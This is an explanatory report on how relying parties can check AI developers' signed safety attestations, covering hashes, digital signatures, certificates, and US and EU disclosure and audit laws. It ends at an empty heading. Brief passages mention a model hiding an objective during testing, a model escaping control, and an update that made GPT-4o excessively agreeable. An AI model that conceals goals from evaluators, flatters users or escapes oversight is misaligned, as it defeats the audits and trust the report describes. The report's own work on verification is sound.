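# Verifying AI developers' signed safety attestations while protecting confidential material

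## What a signed safety attestation is and what checking it involves

A safety attestation is a signed statement by a named party about the safety of an AI model, or about the safety practices of the company that developed it. Developers issue attestations about their own work, and outside auditors issue them about developers. A relying party is anyone who must decide whether to act on an attestation, such as a hospital that wants to buy access to a model, a regulator, a journalist or a foreign government. Relying parties rarely see the evidence, because much of it is commercially valuable or would be dangerous to publish, so they have only the document, its signature and whatever they can check from outside.

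Attestations take three forms. In a safety statement, a developer reports its own test results, safeguards or compliance with its own rules. These statements range from a few lines to hundreds of pages. The short ones include written representations, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists among an auditor's sources. These are signed statements in which managers confirm a responsibility, an activity or a fact. In a compute declaration, a developer states how many operations (single additions and multiplications) it used to train a model. This number roughly indicates how capable the model may be, and some statutes impose duties based on it. An audit certificate is an independent auditor's signed conclusion on whether a developer or a model meets stated requirements.

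### An invented example

In this invented example, Developer D publishes a short signed statement about its model, M. D declares that it used 1.7 × 10^26 operations to train M, that M refused 485 of 500 confidential prompts asking for help with hazardous tasks, and that an auditor found D "substantially compliant" with the requirements that apply to it. D has blacked out the entire annex to the statement.

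The statement includes all three forms, but D's signature is not equally good evidence for each. D can vouch for its own operation count and its own test. On the audit, D's signature shows only that D reports a favourable conclusion. For an audit certificate, a relying party needs the auditor's signature on the auditor's own wording. The refusal figure shows that M answered 15 of the prompts, 3% of the total, but outsiders cannot tell whether those answers were harmless or the worst of the set.

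### Verifiable claims

The idea behind such checks goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report that grew out of an April 2019 workshop. Developers had by then adopted many ethics principles, but outsiders had few ways to tell whether anyone followed them. The report proposed verifiable claims, which are falsifiable statements whose likelihood of being true people can assess using evidence and arguments. Brundage and colleagues deliberately chose a looser standard than mathematical proof because few claims about AI development can be established with certainty.

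"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" groups the means of checking into institutions, software and hardware. Two of its ten recommendations anticipate forms of attestation described above: a task force on how to conduct and fund third-party audits, and a trial in which at least one laboratory would estimate the computing power behind a single project in great detail. The paper also adopts a scheme that engineers use in aviation, nuclear power and defence, which separates a claim from the evidence for it and the argument linking them. For Developer D, the claim might be that M seldom helps with hazardous tasks, and the evidence is the 485 refusals. The argument, which D's statement lacks, has to explain why results on 500 prompts chosen by D would indicate how M will respond to real users' requests.

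Brundage and colleagues conceded in 2020 that some important claims cannot be verified at all, and that verification would not by itself make developers behave responsibly. By 2026, Brundage and a largely different group of colleagues were treating secrecy as central to the problem. They argue that publication alone cannot give outsiders well-founded trust, because many details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. They propose that independent auditors read the confidential material and publish their conclusions. The relying party would still have to trust a signed statement about evidence it cannot see, but this statement would come from the auditor.

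### Authentic and true

An attestation is authentic if the named party made it about this model and has not withdrawn it. It is true if it describes the facts correctly. An authentic attestation can still be false, as it would be if D miscounted and M refused only 435 prompts. A true statement can also be inauthentic, such as an accurate account of the test that a stranger posts under D's name.

Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws*, make the same distinction between integrity, which signatures can secure, and truthfulness, which requires outside validation. They propose a signed, machine-readable "risk manifest" that would accompany an AI product. Their sample, for a made-up system that screens job applications, includes a fingerprint of the model, fingerprints of an internal audit and a third-party report, and an identifier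 for the signing key. They note that such a signature ties the claim to a particular actor and prevents undetected edits, but does not make the underlying evaluation correct. They also say it allows people to prove a false claim is false, rather than merely dispute it. This holds only if the evidence eventually comes out. If nobody outside D ever sees the 500 prompts and M's answers, a signature does not make a false count any easier to expose.

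Checking an attestation also involves confirming which model it describes. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) divides every safety claim into two parts. The substantive part is that someone evaluated a particular configuration and it had the stated property. The referential part is that the system people now reach under the same name is that configuration. Model names do not guarantee the referential part, so even an honest attestation can stop applying to the system in use. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. The name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested the model days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

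Withdrawal is easy to overlook because a signature check doesn't detect it. If D retracts its statement tomorrow, the old file will still pass a signature check in ten years. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit conclusions carry an explicit validity period and lapse when their assumptions fail. A relying party then has to look up the current status somewhere other than in the document.

Some statements claim more than any available evidence can show. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, call a safety claim fragile if no independent party can reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. They argue that behavioural tests can show that a model has some capability but not that it lacks a hidden objective, because a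 model that conceals the objective during testing produces the same results as a model that never had one. D's refusal count is fragile because outsiders do not have the prompts and so cannot rerun the test. If D had written "M has no dangerous intentions", the claim would also have been fragile because the evidence was of the wrong kind, and publishing every prompt would not have changed that.

### What developers keep secret, and why

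The most valuable secret is the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone who copies them has the model and can try to remove its safeguards. Developers keep their training methods secret mainly for commercial reasons. This makes a compute declaration hard to back up in public, because competitors could learn those methods from the supporting records, such as logs of training runs and hardware configurations.

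Test material is confidential partly because prompts about weapons or cyberattacks, and a model's answers to them, could teach a malicious reader how to cause harm. Even harmless questions are kept secret, because a developer that knows them in advance can prepare its model for them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a design that protects both sides' secrets. The developer does not hand over its weights, and the auditor shares its test code and data only with regulators. A company's security arrangements are also confidential, because a precise account of how it guards its weights would help a thief.

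In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described several in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* without naming the software, because more than 99% of the vulnerabilities had not yet been fixed. They acknowledged that this made some of their claims difficult to verify. As a partial remedy, they published fingerprints of the withheld documents and promised to replace each fingerprint with the document itself at most 135 days after reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software. Readers could not judge the claims in April, but they would later be able to check whether a released document was the one Anthropic held at the time.

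A company can also use any of these reasons to hide something embarrassing. An outside reader can't tell whether a black bar covers a recipe for a toxin or a failed test. According to Brundage and colleagues, one of an auditor's tasks is to make sure that companies redact only where appropriate.

### Hashes, keys and signatures

The fingerprints in Anthropic's post are hashes. A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length. Carlini and colleagues give this one for an undisclosed flaw in a program that runs virtual machines:

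`b63304b28375c023abaa305e68f19f3f8ee14516dd463a72a2e30853`

The hash has 56 hexadecimal digits, or 224 bits, which allows about 2.7 × 10^67 different values. The same file always gives the same hash, and anyone can recompute it. Changing one character of the file changes roughly half the bits in the hash.

Schnabl and colleagues require two properties of the hash function in their design, and signatures depend on both. Nobody should be able to work backwards from a hash to a file that produces it (pre-image resistance) or find two different files with the same hash (collision resistance). Collisions must exist because the number of possible files is unlimited, but a good function makes them infeasible to find.

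Comparing hashes can show that two files are the same but not who wrote them, so a forger who alters D's statement can publish a new hash beside it. A digital signature solves this problem with a key pair, two mathematically linked values that D generates together. D keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. D signs the statement by hashing it and combining the hash with the private key to produce the signature. A relying party checks the signature by hashing the copy it received and using the public key to test that hash against the signature.

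This example shows the steps with toy numbers, using RSA, a scheme that Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised in 1977. Suppose D's whole statement is the number 485, and its toy hash is the remainder after dividing by 119, which is 9. D's private key is 77, and the public key is the pair 5 and 119.

- D signs by raising the hash to the power of the private key and keeping the remainder: 9^77 mod 119 = 25. D publishes the statement, 485, with the signature, 25.
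- The relying party raises the signature to the fifth power. 25^5 is 9,765,625, which leaves a remainder of 9 after division by 119.
- The relying party also hashes the statement it received. If that gives 9 as well, the signature is valid.

Now someone changes one character of the statement and leaves D's signature in place.

| Statement received | Hash of what was received | Value recovered from the signature | Result |
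|---|---|---|---|
| 485 | 9 | 9 | valid |
| 495 | 19 | 9 | invalid |
| 366 | 9 | 9 | valid, wrongly |

The second row shows what a relying party sees after tampering. The last row shows why collision resistance matters: 366 and 485 leave the same remainder, so D's signature fits both, and a forger could swap one for the other. Real hash functions are designed to prevent this. The toy key is also weak, because anyone can factor 119 into 7 × 17 and calculate 6 × 16 = 96. The private key is 77, the number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 5 and divided by 96. In practice, RSA uses a number of more than 600 digits in place of 119, and nobody has published a way to factor such a number with existing computers.

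Other signature schemes depend on different mathematical problems being hard to solve, and confidence that a problem is hard can fall. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack affected no systems in use. The finding is a reason to record which scheme the signer used for any attestation that people may consult a decade later, and to sign the attestation again if that scheme weakens.

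A forged figure and a stray space produce the same "invalid" result, so the sensible next step is to fetch a fresh copy from D. A "valid" result means that someone who held the private key signed exactly these characters, but that person may not have been D.

Signatures can also cover files that the public never sees. D could include the hash of the full annex in its statement and sign the statement, which would commit D to the annex's contents without revealing them. *Attestable Audit* (2026) applies this idea to software. Its auditing program issues a certificate that links the hash of private source code to public verdicts on that code.

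### The order of the checks

The checks that take the least effort come first, because if one fails, the more demanding ones may be pointless. Software teams already automate part of this. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a gate for incoming model files that checks their format, then checks any signatures and records of origin, then scans the contents, and finally allows, quarantines or blocks the file. Quarantine suits safety attestations well, because a relying party that cannot complete a check has not shown the statement to be false. The checks on Developer D's statement run in the following order.

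1. Separate the claims and note who makes each one, and compare them with what the law obliges D to publish.
2. Establish that the public key belongs to D, from a source that a forger of the statement could not also have forged.
3. Run the signature check. Then find out whether D has shown everyone the same text, and whether it has since withdrawn or replaced it.
4. Test whether the redacted version matches the full one. Find out where D keeps the full annex and who has read it.
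5. Obtain the audit certificate from the auditor, and read what the auditor examined, over what period, and what "substantially" excuses.
6. Match the Model M that D tested to the Model M now in service. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) sets a similar test for AI agents, in which the recorded identifiers of the model, its tools and its controls must agree with those in force.
7. Look for support for the 485 refusals beyond D's word. A chip can vouch for a test run inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor that encrypts its memory and can prove which software it runs. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement about hidden data is true and reveal nothing else about the data.
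8. Compare the 1.7 × 10^26 operations with records or measurements that D does not control.

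## What the law requires developers to sign, publish and withhold

Several laws require AI developers to publish safety documents, so a relying party can work out which documents should exist before judging the one it has. Developers sign very few of these documents. The laws mostly require developers to post the text on their own websites, allow them to redact parts of it, and set fines for material falsehoods.

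The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers what developers must sign, publish and withhold. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and according to WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026), it was modelled on similar legislation in California and New York. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but two of its main duties, publishing a safety framework and commissioning a yearly audit, start a year later. The act applies to frontier developers, which are those that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most duties fall only on large frontier developers, whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Developer D declared 1.7 × 10^26 operations for Model M, so it is a frontier developer, and we assume that it is also a large one.

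### What Illinois makes public

From 2028, D must publish a frontier AI framework that describes how it identifies, measures and reduces catastrophic risks. The act defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by the model without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from control. D must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. An outsider who finds two different versions can therefore look for a published justification, although the act doesn't require D to keep old versions online.

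From January 2027 every frontier developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, plus a website and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took under the framework. D could report its 485 refusals there, or it could write one sentence saying that M stayed below D's risk threshold. The act does not require D to publish test transcripts or the number of training operations.

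Illinois does not require a framework until 2028, but the summaries for a model released in 2027 cover assessments that D carried out under its framework. A relying party will have to compare those summaries with the framework that California already requires.

D must provide the summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", but the act does not name a format. A file with labelled fields would let software compare the number of prompts in D's report with the number in an evaluator's, or flag a result that changed between two releases. A PDF of prose would make both tasks harder. D may also publish the required information in a larger document such as a system card, the long report that many developers issue with a new model. A relying party may therefore find the same results in two places, and should check that they agree.

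From 2028, an independent auditor must also report each year on whether D has "substantially complied" with these duties, and the lead auditor must sign the report. This is the only signature the act itself requires. D then has 30 days to publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. If D offers only its own summary, as in the invented statement, a relying party should ask for the redacted report.

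Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. From 1 January 2027 they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current one. The statement identifies the company, every name under which it does business, its offices, its main owners and three people to contact. D must renew it every year, and earlier if the model changes hands or the information changes materially. The agency publishes a list of the developers that have filed, without the contact details. A customer who receives a safety statement from an unfamiliar company can check whether it is on the list. But the act does not require developers to file public keys, so the customer cannot use the list to verify that a particular file came from D.

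### Redaction and retention

The Illinois General Assembly allows a developer to redact a document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. These grounds do not include avoiding embarrassment or lawsuits. "Trade secrets" is the broadest ground, because competitors could learn something from almost any detail of how D tests its models.

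In the published version, D must also describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy permits. A label might read "14 prompts that name precursor chemicals; public safety". A relying party can check for these labels without seeing the redacted text. D blacked out its whole annex without explanation, which breaks the rule only if D published the annex to comply with the act, because the rule does not apply to voluntary publication.

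No official approves the redactions in advance. The auditor may read the unredacted versions of everything D publishes under the act, and the audit covers compliance with the redaction rule, so an auditor who finds an unjustified redaction should report it. But D redacts the audit report after the auditor has signed it, and nobody independent has to check those redactions at the time, although the following year's auditor could.

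D must keep the information it redacts for 5 years, and an unredacted copy of each audit report for as long as "a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". Suppose D releases M in March 2027 and retires it, along with its other frontier models, in March 2034. On the natural reading, D could delete the full text behind M's transparency report in March 2032, while people were still using M, but would have to keep the audit reports until March 2039. In a dispute in 2035, D might have no unredacted text to compare with its redacted test summary. The act also does not require D to show that the copy it kept is the one it redacted.

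### What the state receives

Illinois officials have no right under the act to read the full audit report. The developer sends a redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General. If they ask for access to the report, the developer must grant it, but again "with redactions". The auditor is the only outsider entitled to the full evidence. However, the act's secrecy provisions mention unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the state, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain one occasionally, perhaps in a lawsuit.

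Those provisions exempt five kinds of record from the state's Freedom of Information Act: reports of critical safety incidents, assessments of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models, unredacted audit reports, auditors' working papers, and reports by employees. The last exemption refers to reports "made under Section 30", but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. This looks like a drafting error, and it leaves unclear which employee reports are exempt.

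A journalist's request will therefore produce little that D has not already published. D has to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. If D finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The agency's yearly reports, which start in 2029, will describe incidents only in anonymous and aggregated form, so the public may not learn which developer was involved. A hospital could read D's favourable statement about M while the state held a confidential report of an incident involving M.

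### What a false statement costs

Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

Suppose that the 500 prompts concerned weapons capable of mass casualties and M refused only 435 of them. If D knew this and published 485, D would probably have broken the law. If a software fault caused the error and D had checked the count with reasonable care, D would have a defence. The word "misleading" extends the ban to some accurate figures. D could correctly report 485 refusals and still mislead readers by describing the other 15 answers as minor when one gave working instructions for a nerve agent. The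 ban is less likely to cover D's compute declaration, because a count of operations is not obviously a statement about catastrophic risk.

The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company that counts as large, these are just under 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue. Only the Attorney General can sue under the act, so a customer who relied on a false statement has no claim under it. The agency can impose a separate penalty of $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to correct false information in a disclosure filing.

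The penalty clause is also narrower than the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. The ban covers every frontier developer, but the clause names only large ones and does not mention auditors.

The ban gives D a reason to be careful, but it is weak evidence that any particular statement is true. The Attorney General can enforce it only after learning that a statement is false, and the state mostly receives redacted documents and summaries. An employee is the most likely source of that information, and the act protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the state.

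### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026, so a relying party can already look up the documents the law requires. Illinois copied its grounds for redaction, duty to explain redactions, five-year retention period and ban on false statements almost word for word from SB 53. SB 53 does not require an audit or machine-readable summaries. It gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents and caps penalties at $1 million per violation, including repeat violations.

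New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as the Illinois act. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers had to register from November 2026. Legislators amended the RAISE Act in early 2026 to bring its publication rules close to California's. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

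EU law requires developers to disclose more to the regulator and less to the public than US state laws do. Under the EU AI Act (2024), a company that offers a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, must keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The documentation covers the model's design, training and evaluation, including how much computing power the company used. D would have to give the AI Office its operation count on request, but no US state law described here would make D publish it. The company must also give a shorter set of information to companies that build products on the model, and publish a summary of the training data. Companies whose models pose what the act calls systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents.

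The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) explains how a company can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in July 2025. Signatories with systemic-risk models send the AI Office a safety framework and, by the time they release a model, a report on its risks and safeguards. They may redact these documents only where national security law requires it. They publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may leave out commercially sensitive details. Signatories also keep earlier versions of their model documentation for ten years after the model's release.

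Fines under the EU AI Act can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The fines apply to breaches of the act's duties and to giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a formal request. They give companies a strong reason to be accurate, but mainly in what they tell the Commission. Readers outside the Commission cannot check whether the published summary matches the full report.

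| Document | Signer | Redaction rule | Holder of the full text | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois framework and transparency report | None required | Listed grounds only; developer must describe and justify each redaction | Developer, for 5 years | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois audit report, from 2028 | Lead auditor | "Appropriate" redactions on the same grounds | Developer, for the period of deployment plus 5 years | $1 million, then $3 million, for the developer |
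| Illinois disclosure statement | Act names no signer; agency sets the form | Agency publishes a list of filers without contact details | Agency | $1,000 a day |
| California framework and transparency report | None required | Same grounds and duty to explain as in Illinois | Developer, for 5 years | $1 million per violation |
| New York framework and transparency report | None required | Close to California's | Developer | $1 million, then $3 million |
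| EU technical documentation | None required | Not public | Developer; AI Office on request | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Risk report under the EU code | None required | Public summary only where needed | Developer and AI Office | As above, for breaches of the EU AI Act |
| Auditor's report under the White House accord | Not specified | No duty to publish | Company and its board committee | None |

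### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The accord is voluntary and adds no regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, assign an internal team to check that its controls work, have an independent auditor or evaluator assess those controls, and appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

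All of these reports stay inside the company. The four layers do not require companies to publish an auditor's findings or send them to the government. Each company can also choose its own auditor and methods. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories have no common government-appointed auditor and no single way of testing. Two companies could therefore both announce that they had passed an audit under the accord after very different examinations.

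Work to carry out the accord had only just begun when officials met the signatories on 3 December 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines they set. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have their board committees meet by the same January date to review compliance. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that the companies agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and stressed the need for standards for auditing internal controls.

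If D claimed today that an auditor had confirmed its compliance with the accord, a relying party should ask which standard the auditor used. The accord sets no penalty for a false answer, though US consumer-protection law on deceptive business claims might still apply.

### Federal bills

As of 2 December 2026, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The bill closest to the Illinois act is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

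A bill summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes a yearly independent audit, after which the developer would publish a redacted report and send it to federal officials and to the attorneys general of states that opt in. The Commerce Department would keep a public registry of developers. The bill text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) also provides for federal licences for "independent verification organizations", which could give relying parties an official way to check an auditor's standing.

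The bill could also affect which documents state laws require. As first introduced, it would stop states from adding their own substantive duties for AI developers on disclosing risks, undergoing outside audits and reporting incidents, all of which the Illinois act covers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan released an outline, but not the full text, of a revised version on 19 November that would leave more protective state laws in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

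Anthropic has privately circulated a competing draft among members of Congress. It would require outside evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and regularly review each developer and its models (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). The evaluators would have to report certain imminent risks to the department within 72 hours. The draft would also override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

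If an equivalent federal law passes, D might no longer have to follow the Illinois rules directly. The Illinois General Assembly allows a developer to comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, once the state agency has designated it as equivalent and the developer has declared its choice. The federal rules would have to require independent audits at least as strict as those in Illinois. A relying party who cannot find an Illinois document should check whether D has made this declaration.

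### Digital signatures, hashes and public logs

None of the state or EU rules described above requires a developer to digitally sign its safety documents, publish their hashes or enter them in a transparency log, and neither does the accord.

The Illinois act comes closest on signatures, but it does not say what form the lead auditor's signature must take. US law generally accepts a typed name or a scanned signature if the person meant to sign, but anyone can copy a scanned signature into another file. A digital signature would prevent this, but an ordinary digital signature on the full report would not verify against the redacted copy, because redaction changes the file.

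The EU AI Act will require companies that sell high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to sign a declaration, by hand or electronically, that the system meets the act's requirements. This duty does not yet apply, and it does not cover a general-purpose model like M unless someone builds M into such a system.

The EU code of practice goes furthest in guarding against altered records, because its signatories promise to protect their model documentation from unintended changes. The code does not require any particular method, though hashes would be a simple one, and the promise covers records that mostly stay with the company and the AI Office. Illinois could keep its public list of developers as an ordinary web page that officials edit, with no record of earlier entries.

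D can meet all of these publication rules, except the one for the auditor's report in Illinois, with unsigned files on its own website. The web address is then a relying party's main evidence of who wrote them, so anyone who breaks into the site or builds a convincing copy can publish a statement in D's name.

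## Confirming who signed: keys, certificates and registries

A digital signature on Developer D's statement helps only readers who have D's real public key. A forger can generate a key pair in seconds, sign a false statement with the private key and post the public key on a copy of D's website. Anyone who checks the signature with that public key will find it valid. A relying party therefore has to establish that the public key belongs to D and that whoever signed the statement was authorized to speak for D.

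### Four checks on Developer D's signature

Suppose D publishes its statement about Model M as a signed PDF on 10 March 2027, and a hospital is deciding whether to buy access to M.

The hospital first looks for D's public key in a place that someone forging the statement could not also have changed. Keys are too long to compare by eye, so people compare their hashes. The hospital might find the key's hash in an earlier contract with D, or phone D on a number from an old invoice and ask someone to read out the hash. A journalist with no contract can check whether the same key signed statements that D published in previous years.

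Most readers have had no dealings with D, so they need a certificate, a small signed file in which a certificate authority (an organisation that checks identities) states that a particular public key belongs to a particular name. Readers need a second certificate to check the authority's signature. The chain of certificates ends at a root, an authority whose key is already in the hospital's software because the maker of the browser, operating system or PDF reader chose to trust it.

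| Certificate for | Signed by | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| Developer D | Authority I | February 2027 to January 2029 |
| Authority I | Root R | 2024 to 2034 |
| Root R | Root R | 2018 to 2043 |

The hospital's software uses Authority I's key to check the signature on D's certificate, and Root R's key to check the signature on Authority I's certificate. It also checks that Authority I's certificate authorizes it to issue others. Without this check, anyone with an ordinary certificate could issue one in D's name. Root R's signature on its own certificate adds no evidence, so the hospital is relying on the software maker's decision to trust Root R.

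Next, the hospital checks whether D's certificate was valid when D signed. The statement is dated 10 March 2027, when the certificate was valid, but D entered that date itself, so a timestamp is better evidence. D sends the hash of the signed statement to a timestamping authority, which adds the time and signs the result without seeing the statement. In 2030, after the certificate has expired, the timestamp will still show that D signed while the certificate was valid.

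An authority can also revoke a certificate, which means cancelling it early, for example because a thief has copied the private key. Authorities publish signed lists of the certificates they have revoked, and some answer queries about a single certificate. A query reveals to the authority which certificate someone is checking, so a journalist investigating D may prefer to download the whole list. Many programs accept a certificate if they cannot reach the revocation service, so an attacker can hide a revocation by blocking the connection. The hospital should therefore treat the check as unfinished if it gets no answer.

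Last, the hospital should check whether the signer had authority to speak for D. A certificate in an engineer's name shows that the engineer's key signed the statement, but D may never have approved it. The hospital should look for a certificate in D's own name, or for a signatory whose title it can confirm in company filings. If it finds neither, it can ask D's legal department. Even a certificate in D's name shows only that someone with access to D's signing system used it, and companies rarely disclose who has that access.

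D's statement also reports a favourable audit by a firm, Auditor A. The hospital repeats the four checks on A's certificate. It must not take A's key from D, because D could have generated that key itself. If the certificate names only the lead auditor, whose signature Illinois will require, the hospital also needs A to confirm that this person works for A and led the audit.

### Where a developer can publish its key

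The main options differ in who checks D's identity and what a forger would have to do.

| Source of the key | Who checks D's identity | What a forger must do |
|---|---|---|
| D's own website | Nobody, beyond control of the web address | Break into the site or imitate it |
| Commercial certificate authority | The authority | Deceive or break into any authority that the reader's software trusts |
| EU trusted list | A provider under government supervision | Deceive or break into a listed provider |
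| Sector registry | The registry, if its rules require it | Deceive the registry or alter its entry |

D can easily publish the key on its website, but an intruder who can replace the statement there can usually replace the key too. D can make this harder by also printing the key's hash in contracts and regulatory filings, which the intruder does not control.

A commercial authority that issues certificates to companies checks the applicant's details against official records, but this can go wrong when two companies share a name. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and obtained an extended validation certificate for it, the most carefully checked kind for websites. The certificate correctly named his company, but it would have misled anyone who looked only at the name, because the payments company Stripe is registered in Delaware.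 A hospital checking an AI developer's certificate should therefore also compare the place of registration and the company number. Sigstore, a free signing service used mainly for software, avoids long-lived keys. It issues short-lived certificates tied to a login and records them in a public log.

The EU has a government-supervised system under its eIDAS regulation of 2014, which it amended in 2024. An electronic seal is a digital signature in the name of an organisation rather than a person. For a qualified seal, the strongest kind, a supervised provider must verify the organisation's identity, and the private key must stay in a certified device. The certificate gives the organisation's name and, where it has one, its registration number. Each member state publishes a signed list of its supervised providers, and the European Commission publishes a signed list of those lists. A relying party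 can therefore trace D's seal to a government list rather than rely on a software maker's choice of which providers to trust.

Providers must undergo an outside audit at least every two years. They must publish a revocation within 24 hours of receiving the request, and cannot reverse it. EU courts must presume that data under a qualified seal are intact and came from the named organisation, so anyone who disputes this has to produce evidence. Courts need not presume that the data are true, and a seal on a false refusal count is still valid.

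A sector registry could list a signer's key, role and current standing, so the hospital could answer several of its questions in one place. No AI law described so far creates such a registry for developers' keys, but California has passed a law to create one for auditors.

### California's AB 1405 and SB 813

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a registry of auditors, and SB 813 creates an official designation for those with proven expertise. Both assign this work to the state's Government Operations Agency. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) and *SB 813* (2026) contain the chaptered texts, the final versions filed as law. The dates in these texts replace those in earlier drafts, one of which would have opened the registry in January 2027.

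Under AB 1405, the agency must open the registry by 1 January 2029. From that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit is one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. A would have to register before auditing D's compliance with California's SB 53, but it is less clear that the act covers an audit under Illinois law. Illinois audits also start a year earlier, so A could report on D before the registry exists.

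The agency will give each auditor a unique registration number and publish it with the auditor's business name, contact details and any certifications. The entry will also include the California laws the auditor checks compliance with, a description of up to 500 words, and the auditor's standard operating procedure with trade secrets redacted. Auditors have 90 days to report material changes, so an entry may be three months out of date.

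The act requires the registration number on advertisements for covered audits but not on audit reports. The number is also public, so a forger can copy it onto a false certificate. The hospital would learn more by using the contact details in the registry to ask A whether it issued the certificate. The act does not require auditors to register public keys, but A could put the hash of its key in its 500-word description, which the agency would have to publish.

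A registered auditor must give the company it audits a report with a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the act. The act does not require a digital signature, and the company does not have to publish the report. The auditor must also meet rules on independence and competence, and keep the report and its supporting documents for at least ten years.

The agency may remove an auditor from the registry for any violation of the act and refer the case to the Attorney General or another enforcement authority. It must first give the auditor written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. It must also keep misconduct reports until ten years after the auditor's registration ends, but the act does not require it to publish them or to list former auditors. A reader in 2032 may be unable to tell whether A lost its registration or never had one. Relying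 parties should save a dated copy of the auditor's registry entry when they check a certificate.

Licensed accountants can meet the act's rules on reports and independence by following their professional standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the act, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. If A is an accounting firm, the hospital should check both its registry entry and its licence with the board.

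### Independent verification organizations

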